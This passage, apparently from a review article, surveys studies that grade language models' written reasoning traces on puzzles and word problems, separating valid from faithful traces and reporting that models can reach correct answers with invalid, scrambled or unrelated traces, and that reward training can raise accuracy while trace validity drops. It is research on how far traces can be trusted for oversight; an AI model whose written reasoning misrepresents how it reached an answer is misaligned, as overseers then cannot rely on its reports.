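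Their second argument is that a model has to do part of the computation for a hard enough puzzle in its trace. For each token, the model passes its input through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive steps it can carry out before it writes something down. A search has no fixed length, so to complete a long one, the model has to record intermediate results in its output and read them back, as a person does with pencil and paper.

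Nwadike and colleagues want researchers to judge traces on two properties. A *valid trace* is one in which every step is correct under the rules of the problem and fits with the other steps and the conclusion. A *faithful trace* reflects the information that the model relied on to produce its answer. (A valid trace is not the same thing as a valid measure.)

A trace can be valid but not faithful. For example, a model that has memorized a solution for 4, 9, 10 and 13 from its training data might write out 13 − 9 = 4, 10 − 4 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24. A trace can also be faithful but not valid, as when a model skips all additions because it incorrectly infers that none of them leads to 24, and writes down that inference.

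For a puzzle, a program can often check validity from the text and the rules, but checking faithfulness takes an experiment. Nwadike and colleagues suggest changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes too. If a tester replaces 13 − 9 = 4 with 13 − 9 = 5 and the model still finishes with 4 × 6 = 24, the written step may have played no part in the answer. But a model that corrected the false subtraction would also reach 24, so the tester can mistake error correction for an unfaithful trace.

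### Error categories made by hand

Grading puzzle traces once involved a lot of reading. *Step-by-Step Reasoning to Solve Grid Puzzles* (Tyagi, Parmar and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, on 274 logic grid puzzles. The best model solved 5.1% of them, so the final answers showed little about how the models differed.

The researchers split each trace into sentences and looked for a premise and a conclusion in each. This gave five broad categories: both right, both wrong, a right premise with a wrong conclusion, a wrong premise with a right conclusion, and no conclusion. Nine subcategories described what had gone wrong, six for premises (such as a made-up clue or an earlier mistake carried forward) and three for conclusions (such as failing to eliminate every option a clue ruled out). They read 30 traces at a time, adding categories as new errors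 turned up, and by 150 traces they had stopped finding new kinds of error.

GPT-4o then applied the categories to all 1,370 traces. On a sample of 20, it agreed with the researchers about roughly 86% of the steps. That is accurate enough to identify common errors, but not to verify a whole trace. At that rate, it would disagree with the researchers about nearly three steps in a 20-step trace. If the disagreements were independent, it would agree with them on every step in about 5% of such traces.

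Tyagi and colleagues also devised PuzzleEval, which scores a model's individual steps. GPT-4o extracts the matches that the model accepted or rejected at each step, then compares them with the solution table. The models often wrote correct steps in puzzles they failed to solve, as expected from the pⁿ arithmetic. But PuzzleEval gives a lucky guess that matches the table the same credit as a deduction.

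The categories also reflect the models of 2024. One of the six premise errors is an assumption that goes beyond the clues, often beginning "Let's assume". Reasoning models make such assumptions deliberately, to see whether they lead to a contradiction. A grader for their traces has to distinguish testing an assumption from asserting it.

### Turning a trace into a graph

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) did more of the grading with code. Their benchmark has 420 grid puzzles, with five for each of 21 kinds at each of four difficulty levels.

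| Model | Trivial | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.8% | 69.5% | 58.1% | 5.7% | 54.3% | 12,867 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.1% | 53.3% | 44.8% | 0.0% | 43.8% | 23,038 |
| Kimi K2 | 77.1% | 56.2% | 41.0% | 1.0% | 43.8% | 36,343 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69.5% | 44.8% | 21.0% | 0.0% | 33.8% | 19,001 |

These percentages imply that DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2 each solved 184 puzzles, although Kimi K2 used 58% more tokens. (The paper's text gives different figures for DeepSeek on two levels, which would raise its total to 190.) The token counts don't show whether Kimi K2 used the extra text to explore more possibilities, recheck its solutions or repeat itself.

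To find out what is in a trace, Berdoz and colleagues convert it into a graph. They demonstrate this on Tents, a puzzle in which the solver places a tent next to each tree so that no two tents touch and every row and column contains a given number of them. The procedure has five steps:

1. GPT-5.2 and a pattern-matching program list the claims in the trace, such as that a particular cell holds a tent. They drop any claim that the text doesn't support.
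2. For each claim, GPT-5-mini looks for the earlier claims from which the model derived it. If there are none, the claim counts as simply stated.
3. A program checks claims about the solution against the true solution, and claims about the clues against the puzzle. It does not penalize an assumption that the model explicitly refutes.
4. The claims become the points of a graph, with an arrow from each premise to the conclusion that the model drew from it.
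5. A formula summarizes the shape of the graph in a single number, called reasoning-flow efficiency.

The third step leaves out claims about the current board, such as that a column already contains a 4, because reconstructing the board from a trace proved unreliable. Such claims made up less than 15% of the total on average for every model and puzzle size. But losing track of the board is a typical failure in a long search, and this procedure can detect it only through its effect on later claims.

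To calculate the efficiency, imagine dividing one unit of flow equally among the claims that have no premises. Each claim passes on all the flow it receives, in equal parts, to the claims that follow from it. Let q(v) be the flow through claim v as a share of the total over all claims. The *entropy* measures how widely the flow is spread:

H = −Σ q(v) log q(v).

If the graph has V claims and stating the solution takes at least C claims, then

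efficiency = (log V − H) ÷ (log V − log C).

Suppose that a graph has 64 claims and the solution takes eight of them. The efficiency is 0 if all 64 claims share the flow equally, one-third if only 32 do, and 1 if only eight do.

The name is slightly misleading, because the formula measures how concentrated the flow is, so a trace without waste can score badly. In a single chain of deductions, all the flow passes through every claim, so the shares are equal and the efficiency is 0, provided the chain is longer than the solution. A high score requires many claims to feed into a few. Real traces start from many clues, so a single chain is an extreme case, but it is a reason to be careful about calling a low-scoring trace inefficient.

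Berdoz and colleagues calculated the score for 85 traces in which a model had solved a Tents puzzle. The score had almost no correlation with the number of tokens (−0.05) and a modest one with the share of claims that were correct (0.33). They also compared ten failed traces with 35 successful ones on puzzles of the same sizes. The failed traces had a lower average efficiency (0.055, compared with 0.127) and a smaller share of correct claims (78%, compared with 90%). This suggests that the graphs capture something about the quality of the working. But the number of claims in the graph predicted the share that were correct better than the score did, with a correlation of −0.67. Berdoz and colleagues attribute this to harder puzzles producing both larger graphs and more errors.

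The arrows in the graphs are less dependable than the checks on individual claims. When the researchers inspected 200 derivations by hand, 75.5% were fully correct, and most of the others lacked a premise. The score also depends on what counts as part of the trace. On the same traces, it was between 0.82 and 0.95 counting the solution claims that the pattern-matching program found, and about 0.15 without them. The graphs cover only Tents, so they can't explain how DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2 tied across all 21 puzzles.

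### Traces that outsiders cannot see

GPT-5 was the best model in that test, but Berdoz and colleagues did not make graphs for it because they had no access to its raw traces. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all keep raw traces private, as Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*. Users see at most a summary, which is a poor substitute because it can leave out mistakes and dead ends.

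This problem affects comparisons of recent models. In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) graded the visible reasoning of eleven models on 400 rebus puzzles, in which pictures and the arrangement of characters stand for words. When a model appeared to revise its reasoning, they checked whether it really had, whether it found a better hypothesis, and whether it kept that hypothesis. No simple program can check such steps. GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.8 Max, both also among the models tested, reached 87% to 94% agreement on three basic judgments about a sample of 50 reasoning traces.

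GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 2.5 Flash also tied, each solving 19.5% of the puzzles. When GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to reconsider, it made a real revision 67% of the time, compared with 26% for Gemini. Gemini's revisions led to a better hypothesis more often, 73% of the time compared with 47%. End-to-end accuracy might conceal a real difference in how the models revise, but the measured gap may mostly reflect how much reasoning each company shows. The visible reasoning averaged 105 characters per puzzle for GPT-5.6 Sol, about one sentence, and 2,737 for Gemini.

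The results are easier to interpret for a model that writes out a lot of its working. Doubao 2.1 Pro, which wrote about 13,900 characters per puzzle, found a better hypothesis 1,084 times and failed to keep it 653 times. Its end-to-end accuracy of 41% does not show this. Guo and colleagues describe the traces as behavior and do not assume that they are faithful. This limit is sensible because a model that writes down a better idea and then drops it has a problem worth knowing about, whether or not the traces are faithful.

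### Correct answers with invalid traces

Even a complete trace can mislead. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) studied computer-generated word problems from an existing collection called iGSM. A program can identify which quantities each answer depends on, so it can check every step.

In one biologically unrealistic example, a salt marsh has 21 manatees, each with 18 ilea and 21 salivary glands, and the question is how many organs the marsh has. Numbers wrap around to 0 after 22, so 21 + 18 gives 16 instead of 39, and 21 × 16 gives 14. To count as valid, a trace must define each quantity before using it, use exactly the quantities each step requires, get the arithmetic right and end with the quantity in the question. If the model adds the number of ilea to the number of manatees instead of the number of salivary glands, the answer is still correct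 because both numbers are 21, but the trace is invalid because that step uses the wrong quantity.

The researchers trained a model with 124 million parameters on problems of up to 15 operations, using only valid traces. They then tested it on longer problems, 4,096 at each length.

| Operations | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
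| 15 | 4,047 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 | 31.6% |

The 750 traces on the hardest problems that were marked invalid were marked so for different reasons. The program could not parse 352 of them, and some of those may have been no worse than the malformed mazes that Davis and colleagues counted as failures. In 234, the model used a wrong quantity that did not change the value, as in the manatee example. In another 119, it calculated a wrong value and later multiplied it by zero. Excluding the traces that did not parse, 398 of the 2,376 correct answers (17%) came with a trace that definitely contained an error.

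In these problems, a mistake is also unusually likely to leave later results correct. With only 23 possible values, two quantities are often equal by chance, and multiplying by zero can cancel an earlier mistake. In a Sudoku, by contrast, a wrong digit stays wrong until the model replaces it.

A correct answer was still evidence of a valid trace. On the hardest problems, 68% of correct answers had one, compared with 6% of wrong answers. A wrong answer can follow a trace counted as valid because the program does not check whether the model added or multiplied. For the same reason, other traces counted as valid may also contain errors.

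Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in mazes in an earlier study, *Beyond Semantics*. They trained models from scratch on mazes paired with records of A*, a standard search method that finds a shortest path. A program replayed each record a model wrote and rejected it at the first illegal operation. On new mazes as hard as those in training, 88% of the correct solutions came with a valid record, compared with 52% on the hardest mazes. The model solved only 16% of those 500 hardest mazes, so the 52% represents about 42 of 81 correct solutions.

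A single error makes such a record invalid, and the records are long. Each operation takes five tokens, so a record of 4,000 tokens contains about 800 operations. If errors were independent, an error rate of one in 1,200 operations would leave only about half of such records valid. The share of valid records therefore has the same weakness as end-to-end accuracy on long puzzles, because a record with one error in 800 operations counts the same as one that is wrong throughout.

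### Training on scrambled and unrelated traces

To test whether models need valid traces, Puduppully and colleagues trained more models on traces in which the tokens of the first few sentences were shuffled. In the mildest version, about a fifth of the tokens were shuffled. None of the traces this model wrote passed the check, yet it solved 60% of the hardest problems, compared with 58% for the model trained on clean traces. That difference is small, since two training runs on clean traces could differ by ten points.

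The rest of each trace was still in order, though, so the model could have done much of its written work there. Scrambling more of the trace lowered accuracy more. At the next level of scrambling, accuracy on problems with 20 operations was 44%, compared with 83% for clean traces and 18% for a model that wrote no trace.

Both research groups also tried swapped traces, pairing every training problem with the working for a different one. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, ran a related test on question answering. Their traces gave the type of question and the facts needed to answer it, and both were wrong in the incorrect version. In all these experiments, the final answers in the training data were correct. The table gives the accuracy of the trained models. The question-answering results are for Qwen3-1.7B.

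| Task | Correct traces | Unrelated or incorrect traces | No traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, 1 to 15 operations | 100.0% | 81.7% | 87.6% |
| Arithmetic, 15 operations | 98.8% | 19.9% | 24.7% |
| Arithmetic, 20 operations | 83.3% | 16.5% | 18.0% |
| Mazes without loops | 79.9% | 83.3% | 10.0% |
| Questions about overlapping dates | 52.9% | 63.9% | 60.3% |
| Questions from search-engine users | 26.3% | 20.3% | 3.4% |
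| Simple reading comprehension | 94.4% | 95.2% | 97.9% |

In the mazes, unrelated traces worked at least as well as correct ones and far better than none. With a second set of training mazes, which could contain loops, unrelated traces beat correct ones by a much larger margin, 89.1% to 56.2%. In arithmetic, however, unrelated traces were worse than no traces. With them, the model scored barely above the roughly 15% it could get on 20-operation problems by always answering zero.

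Puduppully and colleagues suggest that longer arithmetic problems require more sequential steps, whereas the unfamiliar mazes differed in structure but not in grid size. If so, the content of the trace starts to matter when a problem needs more steps than the model can take without writing. This agrees with Nwadike and colleagues' argument about fixed layers and is the best evidence here that a trace can be part of the computation.

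The question-answering results are inconclusive. Bhambri and colleagues made seven comparisons across three datasets and three models, and correct traces beat incorrect ones in four. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, did slightly better with correct traces than with incorrect ones, and better still with none. Questions that a model can answer just as well without written steps are a weak test of what those steps contribute.

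Valmeekam and colleagues also gave their maze models reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions. This makes the result more relevant to commercial reasoning models, whose training also rewards correct final answers. The accuracy of the model trained on mazes with loops rose from 56% to 89%, but the share of its correct solutions with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%. The other model's accuracy rose from 80% to 90%, and the share with a valid trace stayed at 97% to 98%. So rewarding correct answers can make a model better at a puzzle while its written steps get worse, though it doesn't always.

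Training also affects how concise a trace is. Models trained on iGSM normally calculate only the quantities the question requires, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign of planning. But every trace in their training data was that concise. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem, only 40% of its traces on 15-operation problems contained no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the model trained on concise traces. They also gave the concise-trained model the same problems with a different question at the end. It then calculated unneeded quantities in 3.7% of its correct solutions to 20-operation problems, up from 0.4%, and most of the unneeded quantities were ones the old question would have required. A score for focused reasoning, like that of Berdoz and colleagues, may therefore partly reflect the style of a model's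 training examples.

### How far the objection goes

Kambhampati and colleagues, who include several researchers from the maze and question-answering studies, accept that writing a trace improves a model's answers, but argue that what the text means to a reader need not match how the model uses it. They want people to stop treating traces as a record of thought and to base their trust on checks of the answer itself. In an experiment by members of the group, seeing a trace or a summary made people more likely to accept wrong answers.

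The experiments show that a model can benefit from a trace that is invalid or even irrelevant, but they do not show how often large commercial models do. Most of the models were small, and researchers trained the arithmetic and maze models from scratch on one kind of problem. Valmeekam and colleagues got broadly similar maze results from Qwen3-8B, which had ordinary training before its maze training, but it is also a small model. Puduppully and colleagues warn against applying their figures directly to the most advanced systems.

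An invalid trace also does not show that the model did no reasoning. A model may do part of the work correctly in its internal layers and write it down badly. Puduppully and colleagues did not test whether their traces were faithful, so their results do not show whether the model relied on the faulty steps. They also found that clean traces helped most on longer problems, where researchers most want to know how a model reasons.

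In reply to the general objection, Nwadike and colleagues argue that faithfulness should be measured and improved, and that imperfect faithfulness is no reason to give up on traces. They cite training methods that make answers depend more strongly on the written steps. This is a reasonable research program, but it doesn't help someone who has to interpret a trace score today. Without evidence of faithfulness, the score describes the quality of the written steps. That is useful to a teacher or programmer who needs steps they can follow, but it is a weaker guide to the model's ability.

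### Asked steps and observed steps

FineReason's tests avoid the problem of faithfulness because they grade a verdict or a move and ignore the explanation. They also work on models with hidden traces, and they give every model the same positions. A trace, by contrast, covers only the positions that the model's own choices led to. A strong solver may never enter a dead end, so its trace won't show whether it can get out of one. A weak solver may make its first mistake so early that most of its later steps start from unsolvable positions.

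A model may handle a position differently when asked about it than when it reaches it while solving a puzzle. This may partly explain why Flash Thinking solved most of the graph-coloring puzzles despite its low state-transition score on them. Its traces might have shown whether it corrected mistakes along the way or rarely made them.

Guo and colleagues combined the two approaches in an experiment. They took points in a model's own traces where it had identified a conflict between its hypothesis and the evidence, and had it continue from there with or without its earlier reasoning. Without that reasoning, the model was significantly less likely to keep its wrong candidate, but it found the right answer only slightly more often. The result is exploratory and comes from rebus puzzles. If it also holds for Sudoku, a model that identifies a dead end in a fresh prompt may still fail to abandon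 the same position after long reasoning of its own.
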